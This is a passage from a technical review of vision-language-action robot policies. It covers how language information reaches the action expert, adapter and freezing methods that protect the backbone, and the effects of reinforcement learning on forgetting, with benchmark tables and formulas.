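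Motor information seems to be spread over many dimensions of π0.5's expert. Linear probes that used all 1,024 dimensions recovered the action with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.98, and removing the directions those probes had found made the robot fail. In a separate test, the robot could usually still do its own task after the 15 dimensions of layer 17 most closely tied to movement were set to their values from another task.

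### What passes from the backbone to the expert

Wulff and Cangelosi patched the attention output in the experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, where information from the backbone enters. They changed the instructions of long LIBERO tasks and measured how much restoring one layer's original output affected the flow-matching loss.

In GR00T N1.7, language had most of its effect in about the first ten of 32 layers, and the effect faded past the middle. It also followed a regular pattern that matched the placement of the cross-attention layers. Changing nouns had more effect than changing verbs.

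In π0.5, where verbs mattered slightly more, the effects estimated by attribution patching were strongest in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. But attribution patching was unreliable for this model. When the team reversed directional words, it predicted almost no effect at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, while real patching changed the loss by 0.05 to 0.35. Early layers were also among the most affected under real patching, though the team tested only some of the layers that way.

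Language thus enters both experts early, so the later layers can turn it into movement. This agrees with the *PAIR* probes, where the task was readable long before the action was. But patching only the experts can't show whether the backbone supplied a word, a location or part of a movement.

Grant and colleagues edited the backbone's side of the connection. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a correction to the hidden states at those positions in one layer. The correction was the average difference between the states under the real instruction and under the filler. It was a single direction for π0.5 and a separate vector at each position for GR00T N1.5.

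| Episodes in which the robot did the intended task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 | 91 of 100 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 3 of 100 |
| Filler plus edit | 113 of 150 | 93 of 100 |
| Filler plus random edit of the same size | 6 of 150 | 10 of 100 |
| Filler plus another task's edit | 2 of 150 | 0 of 100 |

In π0.5, the edit worked in layers 2 and 5 of the backbone, but an earlier pilot found no effect in layers 9 and 13. By those later layers, the image positions probably already carry information from the instruction, as attention knockouts by Shi and colleagues suggest.

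The GR00T result is more relevant to a blocked gradient because that model's VLM is frozen. Robot training can't have put a motor code in the VLM, so the edit must have used a representation the VLM already had. The layers after the VLM learned to turn that representation into movement. A policy can therefore work without motor codes in its backbone, but this doesn't show that an insulated backbone trained on action tokens stays free of them.

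Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the expert's attention. Instruction positions contributed 25.6 to 27.9 percent for π0.5 on LIBERO, 9.7 percent on a real robot and about 1.7 percent on RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. These shares probably understate the influence of language, because any instruction information that the image positions have already absorbed counts toward the image positions' share.

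### No matched comparison yet

None of these studies compares an insulated and a coupled version of the same model. Wulff and Cangelosi used the same public copy of π0.5 as Grachev and colleagues. That copy was probably insulated during its general training and coupled during fine-tuning on LIBERO. Fine-tuning did change the backbone, since retrieval fell from 85.4 to 81.8 percent.

GR00T's frozen VLM blocks the action expert's gradient, but no action-token loss trains the VLM on movement. VLA-Adapter normally lets the gradient reach the backbone. The full recipe of Driess and colleagues therefore remains untested on this question.

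NVIDIA's two-by-two test varies the stop-gradient and the action tokens separately, so its robot-arm policies would be good subjects for an editing experiment. Researchers could edit each backbone's representation of the movement while keeping the object and gripper positions fixed, and use edits of the same size in random directions as a control. If action tokens put usable motor information into the backbone, the edit should change the arm's movement to match in the insulated model trained with tokens, but have no effect in the insulated model trained without them. If the edit has no effect in either, the insulated expert is probably computing the movement from the scene.

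### What an inspector of the backbone would miss

The action expert has no vocabulary, and its readout produces motor commands. In π0.5, its hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, so the backbone's unembedding matrix, which takes 2,048-dimensional inputs, can't be applied to them. Someone could train a map from the expert's states to words, but it would be a probe and need the usual controls.

A fully readable backbone could therefore still give a misleading picture of what the robot is about to do. Jiang and colleagues repeated their object-swapping test on a real arm. Probes could again recover the requested object, but π0.5 went for it in only 10.8 percent of trials and for the original object in 80.8 percent. In one simulated example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for the new target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped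 the tomato sauce. A monitor that found "BBQ sauce" in the backbone would have correctly identified the requested object but not the one the robot grasped.

A monitor could catch such cases by checking the expert's output as well. The expert predicts a whole chunk of commands before the arm carries them out, so the monitor could trace the planned path through the camera image and see which object it leads to. If the backbone decodes to "spoon" and the path ends at a knife, the robot could stop. The check would have to use the chunk the robot is about to execute, because a second chunk generated from different noise might take another route. It would also work only when the path of a movement shows its purpose. A robot that lifts a cup to drop it may start exactly like one that lifts it to put it away.

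## Can low-rank adapters or partial freezing protect the backbone?

Engineers can let the action expert's gradient reach the backbone but restrict what it changes there. The methods range from training small add-on matrices to removing part of the gradient. All of them avoid fully freezing the backbone, which gave 0 percent success when Driess and colleagues tried it. But most of them restrict how the weights change, and a small change in the weights can change the hidden states a lot.

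### A small update can still swap two words

The small additions that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes to a fixed weight matrix $W$ are the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has 896 rows and columns and the rank $r$ is 64, then $A$ is 64 by 896 and $B$ is 896 by 64. Training adjusts 114,688 numbers instead of 802,816. For any input, the adapter's contribution lies in a fixed subspace of at most 64 of the 896 dimensions, but nothing limits the contribution's size.

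Even rank 1 is enough to change what a state decodes to. In the earlier two-dimensional example, (3, 1) reads as "left" and (1, 3) as "up". Suppose a layer passes states on unchanged, and training adds

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

with $\alpha/r = 1$. The state (3, 1) becomes (1, 3) and the state (1, 3) becomes (3, 1), so the two words trade places. CKA stays at 1, because the swap is a reflection. An update of rank 64 has room for 64 such swaps in a single layer.

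Dalal and colleagues trained their backbone by plain behaviour cloning, with rank-64 adapters on all its linear layers and only the action loss, and its language geometry still collapsed. However, they periodically merged the adapters into the main weights, so the total change could have exceeded rank 64 if new adapters started from zero after each merge. Hancock and colleagues' model kept most of its language ability with adapters alone, but its much larger size and its use of actions expressed in words may also have helped.

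Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, made a closer comparison by training the same VLM, PaliGemma 2, with the same flow-matching loss, either updating all the language model's weights or using rank-16 adapters. After 1,500 steps, the loss on image questions had risen from about 0.39 to 0.776 with all the weights trainable and to 0.512 with adapters. With adapters, the loss held steady for about 200 steps before climbing, so the adapters slowed the damage but didn't stop it.

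A higher rank lets the action loss change the backbone more, and robot policies may need a higher rank than language models do. According to *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026), ranks of 4 to 8 are enough for language models, but adapting a robot policy may take a rank of about 128 or nearly the full rank. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found instead that π0 did as well with adapters as with full fine-tuning across a range of ranks, and recommends 16 to 32. However, its main comparison trained the whole vision encoder. Performance dropped substantially when the encoder also used adapters, so the recommended recipe leaves the encoder unprotected.

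The number of trainable weights is also a poor guide to how much a network's behaviour can change. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) trained one row or column of a weight matrix at a time and often matched full fine-tuning on language and vision tasks.

The position of the adapters also matters. *VLAFlow* (2026) compares adapters in the action expert, in the language backbone and in both. Only putting them in the action expert alone, which keeps the VLM frozen, guarantees that the backbone computes the same states as before on the same input.

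### Limiting the weights or anchoring the states

Dalal and colleagues tested whether simpler restrictions could replace their anchoring loss, which keeps hidden states close to those of the original VLM:

| Average success, percent | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 43.1 | 59.9 |
| Rank-64 adapters (baseline) | 61.0 | 85.1 |
| Rank 32 | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| A tenth of the learning rate | 55.8 | 71.3 |
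| Adapter scaled to 90 percent after training | 61.8 | 85.0 |
| Adapter scaled to 75 percent after training | 59.0 | 82.5 |
| Adapter weight decay | 62.4 | 85.6 |
| Anchoring | 68.1 | 87.3 |

Weight decay, which shrinks the adapter slightly at every step, was the only simple restriction to beat the baseline on both benchmarks. Its gain on LIBERO-Plus was only half a point, and the baseline's score there varied by about 0.3 points between training runs. The lower learning rate may have left the policy undertrained.

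In every version except the frozen one, the action loss reaches the adapters in all layers. With the anchoring loss, CKA at text positions averaged 0.95 across layers. Dalal and colleagues report no CKA or language score for the five simpler restrictions, so some of them may have preserved language without helping the robot.

### Some directions matter more than others

Scaling an adapter down moves the whole backbone part of the way back to the VLM. In Dalal and colleagues' test, scaling the adapter down by a quarter lowered the robot's score by less than three points. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing on π0 with FAST tokens and got a much worse result. With the weights 90 percent of the way from PaliGemma to the policy, success on three LIBERO suites fell from 70–88 percent to 5–17 percent. At 70 percent of the way, success was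 zero, and accuracy on VQAv2 image questions had recovered only to 15.3 percent, compared with PaliGemma's 53.8 percent. This policy had gone through large-scale robot training, so its weights had probably moved much further from the VLM's than Dalal and colleagues' adapters had.

Aissi and colleagues then split the weight change in each layer into separate directions with a singular value decomposition and gave each direction its own coefficient:

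$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

The products $u_k v_k^\top$ are the directions, $\sigma_k$ are their sizes, and each $\alpha_k$ lies between 0 (drop the change) and 1 (keep it). Training adjusts only the $\alpha_k$. It uses a text loss on PaliGemma's captions of LIBERO frames, an action loss on the policy's own movements, and two terms that keep the outputs close to those of the original models. For π0.5 the action loss is flow matching, so the expert's gradient affects the backbone, but only by adjusting how much of each existing change is kept.

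| Percent | VQAv2 accuracy | LIBERO Spatial | LIBERO Goal | LIBERO Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| Merged, one coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Merged, one coefficient per direction | 48.7 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 93.3 |

The result shows that these LIBERO tasks don't need most of the weight changes that hurt π0.5's answers. It doesn't show that π0.5 had kept its language ability in a hidden form, because the merged model gets that ability from PaliGemma's weights. Merging with one coefficient per layer failed, which suggests that useful and harmful changes occur within the same layers.

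The method worked less well for π0 with FAST tokens, which reached 28.9 percent on VQAv2 and lost about nine points on each robot suite. Aissi and colleagues suspect that words and actions are harder to separate in this model because they share one output head. They tested captioning, question answering and robot success, but didn't examine hidden states.

### Holding some layers closer to the VLM

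Layer-wise methods assume that some parts of the network need more protection than others. Huang and colleagues first tested this by freezing parts of the language model in two small policies, one for each benchmark:

| Frozen part | LIBERO-90 success, percent | SimplerEnv success on familiar tasks, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 13.5 |
| Early language layers | 91 | 0.0 |
| All language layers | 29 | 0.0 |
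| Whole backbone | 19 | 0.0 |

Freezing the early language layers helped one policy and ruined the other. It also didn't preserve those layers' hidden states, because the vision encoder kept training and changed their input.

Their method, MAPS, pulls weights back towards their starting values $\theta_0$ instead of freezing them. After an ordinary training step has produced new weights $\tilde\theta$, it applies

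$$\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \lambda_k\, r\,(\tilde\theta - \theta_0), \qquad r = \frac{\max(0,\ \tilde\gamma - \gamma)}{\tilde\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ are the distances from $\theta_0$ before and after the step. With $\lambda_k = 1$ the correction cancels any growth in distance, and with $\lambda_k = 0$ it does nothing. By the printed rule, it applies only when the loss gradient favours moving back towards $\theta_0$ but the optimizer's step, which also carries momentum, moves away.

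The strength of the restriction in MAPS falls in equal steps through the network. In the published algorithm, with a maximum of 0.5, the strength is 0.5 for the DINOv2 encoder, 0.33 for SigLIP, 0.17 for the layers connecting vision to language, and 0 for the language model, which therefore trains without restriction. The action loss still reaches every weight, and there is no text loss. MAPS therefore gives the least protection to the language model, the part of the backbone to which a logit lens is applied.

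MAPS can still improve robot performance. In a small policy with continuous outputs, it raised success on unfamiliar SimplerEnv tasks from 8.9 to 35.8 percent, compared with only 13.6 percent when the same strength was applied everywhere. In a similar policy with discrete actions, MAPS raised success only from 32.9 to 34.4 percent. Dalal and colleagues ran MAPS in their own setup and got 64.9 percent on LIBERO-PRO and 86.3 percent on LIBERO-Plus, better than weight decay but worse than anchoring. Most of the LIBERO-PRO gain over the baseline came from scenes with swapped object positions, where success rose from 2.3 to 11.6 percent.

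Huang and colleagues confirmed that vision weights moved less than language weights. They didn't test the policies' language or hidden states.

### Fine-tuning with fewer layers

*Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) deletes layers before fine-tuning. The researchers run a small set of robot examples through a trained policy and compute the CKA between each layer's output and the previous layer's. Where several neighbouring layers have very similar outputs, the researchers keep the first layer and remove some of the rest.

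Removing six of the 18 layers from both parts of π0 barely changed average success on LIBERO, which was 93.9 percent compared with 94.6 for the full model, though success on the long suite fell from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. With only a tenth of the LIBERO data, the smaller model did better than the full one, at 84.6 percent against 77.7. The researchers suggest that having fewer layers reduces overfitting.

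This saves computation but doesn't protect the backbone, since fine-tuning still trains the remaining layers with π0's usual flow-matching loss. It seems that only the image encoder was frozen, since 3.1 of the 3.5 billion weights were trainable. The deleted layers may also have mattered for language, since CKA can miss small but important changes. The team compared hidden states only in a two-dimensional plot, where the states bunched together after layers were removed and spread out again after fine-tuning.

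### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Singh's method, AEGIS, lets the flow-matching gradient into the language model but removes the part that would push hidden states away from their original statistics. Before robot training, it runs 3,000 image questions through the VLM and records the mean $\mu^0$ and standard deviation $\sigma^0$ of each hidden dimension at every layer. During training it compares them with the statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of the current robot batch. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the penalty for one layer is

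$$D = \frac{1}{d}\|\mu - \mu^0\|^2 + \frac{1}{d}\|\sigma - \sigma^0\|^2$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Software then computes two gradients for the layer's weights, $g_{\text{task}}$ from the flow-matching loss and $g_{\text{anchor}}$ from the sum of these penalties over all layers. If their dot product is negative, lowering one loss would raise the other, and AEGIS replaces the task gradient with

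$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{anchor}}}{\|g_{\text{anchor}}\|^2}\; g_{\text{anchor}}$$

For example, let $g_{\text{task}}$ be (3, 1) and $g_{\text{anchor}}$ be (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2 and the squared length of $g_{\text{anchor}}$ is 2, so the formula adds (−1, 1) to the task gradient and gives (2, 2). This is perpendicular to $g_{\text{anchor}}$, so a small step along it wouldn't change the penalty. AEGIS then passes the result to AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient separately. If AdamW halved the second number, the step would follow (2, 1), which conflicts with $g_{\text{anchor}}$ again. So in practice the projection reduces the conflict but may not remove it.

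In Singh's run, about half the layers had a conflict at any given step, but the projection removed only 0.62 percent of the gradient's squared length on average. Singh argues that this small part does the damage because it accumulates. Removing an equally small part in a random direction would test that explanation, but the paper has no such control.

Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, supports the method:

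| Training | Action loss reaching the language model | OK-VQA accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None (original VLM) | none | 60.15 |
| All language weights | flow matching | 57.36 |
| Rank-16 adapters | flow matching, adapters only | 59.32 |
| Stop-gradient | FAST tokens | 59.61 |
| AEGIS | flow matching after projection | 60.23 |

The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. The differences are small, and the reported margins of error come from resampling the questions, so they don't account for random variation in training. The stop-gradient version also trained its language model at a quarter of the others' learning rate, which makes it a weak comparison with insulation.

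Singh trained these models on LIBERO demonstrations but never had them control a robot, even in simulation. With AEGIS, the flow-matching loss fell about as fast as in full fine-tuning, but a model with a low loss on recorded movements may still fail to control a robot. The 1,500 steps covered only 12,000 samples, compared with 320,000 in Dalal and colleagues' runs, so it's unclear whether the protection would last through longer training.

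The penalty can also miss a complete change of words. The states (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a mean of (2, 2) and a standard deviation of (1, 1). The rank-1 swap changes neither, so the penalty is still zero even though "left" and "up" have traded places. Singh plotted the last layer's hidden states in two dimensions, and with AEGIS they stayed near the original ones, but the plot can't rule out such a swap in the other dimensions.

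### A lens test with adjustable adapters

None of these studies used a logit lens, although adapters make one easy to apply. Engineers can turn off an adapter and recover the original VLM exactly, as long as they haven't merged the adapter into the main weights. A monitor that turned off the adapter would get readable answers, but those answers would come from states that don't control the arm.

Researchers could instead raise the adapter's strength from 0 to 1 in small steps, applying the lens to the same robot frames and measuring success at each step. If fitting words disappeared well before the robot became competent, their loss would not be a direct sign of motor skill. Aissi and colleagues' merged π0.5 would allow another test because it performs about as well on LIBERO as the original policy and answers far more questions. If the lens showed fitting words on robot frames in the merged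 model but not in π0.5, the robot's skill on those tasks evidently wouldn't require an unreadable backbone.

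## Does reinforcement learning reopen the gradient path?

The training described so far uses recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot attempts the task itself, and training makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. RL usually follows training on demonstrations, which RL papers call supervised fine-tuning. RL can reopen the gradient path that insulation closes, but two leading recipes for flow-matching policies avoid this by freezing the backbone or keeping the stop-gradient. Policies that output action tokens have no such barrier, so RL updates their backbones directly.

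### Reward supplies no correct action

Most RL methods for robot policies use some version of the policy gradient, which lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(o,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\big]$$

Here $a$ is an action the policy chose after observing $o$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and it is negative when the outcome was worse.

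This causes a problem for insulation, which relies on demonstrated actions as token targets for the backbone. When an attempt fails, the lack of reward doesn't show which tokens would have been correct. Engineers can keep the backbone fixed, train it on reweighted or relabelled tokens from the robot's own attempts, or let the reward gradient reach it through the action expert.

| Design | How reward affects the backbone |
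|---|---|
| Policy that outputs action tokens | directly, through the unembedding matrix |
| Flow-matching expert, backbone frozen | not at all |
| Flow-matching expert, backbone trainable | through the keys and values that the expert reads |
| Insulated expert with a quality label in the prompt | only through the labels on the token targets |

### Action tokens

For a policy that outputs action tokens, the gradient on the final hidden state $h$ is the supervised gradient multiplied by the advantage:

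$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}}{\partial h} = A\Big(\sum_v p_v w_v - w_a\Big)$$

where $w_a$ is the unembedding row of the chosen token. After a success, the state moves towards that row, as if the token had come from a demonstration. After a failure, it moves away.

In the earlier example, the state (3, 1) had a gradient of (0.87, 1.10) for an action token with row (0, −1). If the policy chooses that token and the advantage is −0.5, the gradient becomes (−0.43, −0.55), and one full step moves the state to (3.43, 1.55). The token's score falls from −1 to −1.55, while the score for "left" rises. In a trained policy, words have almost no probability at these positions, so a failure mostly makes other action tokens more likely. RL gradients therefore still pass through the vocabulary, but without a text loss to maintain the words.

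In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA this way on a simulated pick-and-place task, using rank-32 adapters. Their preferred algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. To calculate the advantage, PPO also needs a critic, a network that predicts future reward.

The critic was a new three-layer network on top of the policy's own backbone, so its errors apparently trained the backbone too. This resembles the setup that motivated insulation, but it did no visible harm to the robot's performance. Giving the critic a separate backbone led to similar rewards, but training was 35 percent slower and used 83 percent more memory.

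The team compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 demonstrations, after which adding more stopped helping. The two did about equally well in the training setting, but RL did 42.6 percent better on unseen objects and tables. In wider tests, RL matched supervised training under altered visuals, did better on semantics (such as unseen objects and new wording) and much better when positions changed. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this PPO training is much more resource-intensive than supervised fine-tuning.

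Liu and colleagues suggest that trial and error taught the robot a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object. The improvement on semantics therefore doesn't show that the backbone could interpret more words.

SimpleVLA-RL applies a related algorithm, GRPO, to OpenVLA-OFT. GRPO needs no critic because it compares the rewards of a group of attempts. *πRL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimpleVLA-RL showed RL can improve long-horizon planning when demonstrations are scarce. *πRL* describes OpenVLA-OFT's output as discrete in one place and continuous in another, so it leaves unclear whether the reward gradient passed through the unembedding matrix.

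### Flow matching with a frozen backbone

The policy gradient needs the probability of the chosen action, which is hard to compute for a flow-matching expert. Chen and colleagues solve this by adding a little random noise during denoising. In the simpler of their two versions, each noisy step follows a normal distribution centred on the expert's usual update, so for a fixed noise level $\sigma$ its log-probability is

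$$\log p(A^{\tau+\delta}\mid A^\tau,o) = -\frac{\|A^{\tau+\delta} - A^\tau - \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,o)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The gradient passes through the predicted velocity $v_\theta$ into the expert. It would continue into the VLM backbone, but Chen and colleagues freeze the backbone during RL and train only the 300-million-parameter expert, mainly to save memory. Before that, they fine-tune all 3.3 billion weights on demonstrations with the standard recipe, which lets the expert's gradient reach the backbone. RL therefore doesn't change the backbone that this fine-tuning produced.

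These are their results with the second version, Flow-SDE:

| Success, percent | π0 before RL | π0 after RL | π0.5 before RL | π0.5 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 57.6 | 96.1 | 77.1 | 97.9 |
| ManiSkill (pick-and-place) | 38.4 | 78.8 | 40.1 | 90.9 |
| MetaWorld (50 kinds of task) | 50.8 | 78.1 | 43.8 | 70.7 |
| CALVIN (five tasks in a row) | 57.5 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 87.0 |

On LIBERO, π0.5 started RL after training on only 40 demonstrations and ended slightly above the 96.9 percent scored by the version trained on the full dataset. GR00T N1.5, also with its VLM frozen, rose from 52.5 to 89.9 percent.

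In altered ManiSkill scenes, π0.5's success on the semantic tests rose from 16.6 to 34.5 percent after RL. RL did not change the backbone's weights, so the gain must have come from the expert. This is another reason not to treat better scores on semantic tests as evidence of a better-preserved backbone.

Chen and colleagues suspect that freezing the VLM limited the gains under altered visuals, because success rose by a smaller proportion there than on the training tasks. But success rose by 27.8 percentage points under altered visuals, more than in the semantics (17.9) or execution (23.0) tests. Liu and colleagues trained the backbone, and their RL policy was no more robust to visual changes than their supervised one.

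In one ablation, Chen and colleagues do reopen the gradient path, by adding rank-32 adapters to π0's VLM and training them together with the action expert on LIBERO's long tasks. The policy learned about as well as with a frozen VLM, but only with a fifth of the learning rate and half as many updates per round. They conclude that joint training needs more cautious settings, and suggest that LIBERO's scenes vary too little for joint training to help. They don't report testing this version's language ability.

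### A quality label in the prompt

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, introduces RECAP, a method that uses reward while keeping the stop-gradient. The policy has a four-billion-parameter VLM and an 860-million-parameter expert. A smaller network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Because this network is separate from the policy, its errors never train the policy's backbone. If an action improves the prediction by more than a set threshold, software adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's text input, and otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy then learns to predict the recorded action given the label.

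For example, suppose a robot in the same situation reached left in 70 attempts and right in 30, and that 10 of the left reaches and 20 of the right ones earned a positive label. Imitating all the attempts would make it reach left 70 percent of the time. When given the positive label as input, it should reach right two-thirds of the time, because 20 of the 30 positive attempts went right, and it has therefore learned from reward without a policy gradient.

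A reward doesn't specify which action to predict, so training uses the recorded actions as targets and keeps the supervised losses and the stop-gradient. The backbone learns to predict FAST tokens even from failed attempts, which are given a negative label. Initial training includes web data, but the data for later rounds consist of demonstrations, robot attempts and human corrections for the task at hand. Web co-training therefore apparently doesn't protect the backbone in those rounds, though the stop-gradient still does.

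Amin and colleagues tested the method on real robots that folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. Adding the robots' own experience and human corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter shirt-folding test, two rounds of 600 attempts each raised success to 97 percent without human corrections.

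They also tried PPO on the same data, with a loss that trained both the token predictions and the expert. It needed a tight limit on each update to stay stable and did much worse than RECAP. The comparison puts PPO at a disadvantage because it works best with fresh attempts from the current policy, and the team couldn't collect new robot data every few updates.

The label is readable text, but its meaning comes from the robot data. If a logit lens returned "positive" inside such a policy, the word might refer to a fast way of folding a shirt, not to whether the action is safe or wanted.

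Other methods use demonstrations alongside RL. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) adds a supervised loss on real-world data to each policy update. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes iRe-VLA as combining supervised and RL stages.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that RL causes less forgetting because it is on-policy, meaning that it trains on the current policy's own attempts. Suppose a robot reaches past a cup on the left in 60 percent of attempts, over the top in 30 percent and on the right in 10 percent, and only the left route fails. Keeping just the successes gives a policy that goes over the top 75 percent of the time and right 25 percent. This policy has a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.92 from the starting policy, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds.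 Copying a demonstrator who always goes right also gives a policy that always succeeds, but its divergence is 2.30.

They tested the claim on three language-model tasks and one robot task. In the robot test, OpenVLA learned to pick up a can in simulation, and the team checked whether it could still open and close drawers. In all four cases, RL preserved more of the old abilities than supervised training did when the two had similar success on the new task. These results support the claim beyond language models, but the robot evidence covers only one new skill and one kind of old skill. The supervised demonstrations also came from a different robot policy, RT-1, which may have moved quite differently from OpenVLA.

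Shenfeld and colleagues claim a link between KL divergence and forgetting only for language models and toy models. KL divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variance in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 percent in language models.

Reward may not be what protects old skills. A language model that learned only from its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, did about as well as one trained with GRPO. In the image classifier, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize divergence forgot even less than RL. Insulated robots could benefit from this, because their own successes can serve as FAST-token targets. But learning from a robot's own attempts doesn't guarantee stability. RECAP mixes these attempts with demonstrations, corrections and older data, and restarts each round from the pretrained weights, which Amin and colleagues found helps avoid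 drift.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, provide broader evidence from robots. They trained a VLA on one LIBERO task after another, using GRPO and low-rank adapters, without replaying earlier tasks. "Forgetting" is the drop on earlier tasks, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Suite | Final success on trained tasks, percent | Forgetting, points | Change on tasks held out from training, points |
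|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2 | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| Object | 93.2 | 1.0 | +5.8 |
| Long | 89.8 | −2.4 | +3.3 |

Removing the large pretrained model, the adapters or on-policy RL significantly increased forgetting, so RL wasn't solely responsible for keeping it low. Low forgetting on familiar tasks can also be misleading. Ruiz and colleagues' supervised π0, which did replay old data, kept almost all of its ability in its original scenes but lost most of it in altered ones.

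Chen and colleagues likewise credit RL with avoiding catastrophic forgetting, because π0.5 kept its success on unseen MetaWorld tasks. But they froze the backbone, so it couldn't forget anything, and the result doesn't show how RL would affect a trainable backbone.

### What happens to the hidden states?

Shenfeld and colleagues compared hidden states before and after training in language models and in the small image classifier, but they report no such comparison for the robot policy. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through each language model and measured its similarity to the original model with a variant of CKA that compares each state's nearest neighbours. Similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised training. Like CKA, this score ignores rotations of the hidden states. In the image classifier, changes in activations explained only about half of the variance in forgetting,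 so if a policy keeps its old skills, its activations may still have changed.

The robot results above are success rates, rewards and task speeds, with no probe, CKA score or logit-lens reading of a robot's backbone before and after RL. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) similarly observes that studies of RL for VLAs have mainly examined performance gains.

Even if RL keeps robot policies close to their starting point, that point is a VLA, not the original VLM. OpenVLA had already lost much of its ability to answer questions before Shenfeld and colleagues began their experiments. Staying close to such a policy could preserve both its robot skills and any damage to its language ability.

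Chen and colleagues' π0 would suit a direct test. Researchers could take two copies of the model just before RL and train the VLM adapters with reward in one and on demonstrations in the other, until both copies succeed equally often. They could then apply the logit lens and retrained probes to the original model and both copies, using the same recorded frames. RL also changes where the arm goes, so using each robot's own camera images would mix changes in the backbone with changes in what the robot sees.
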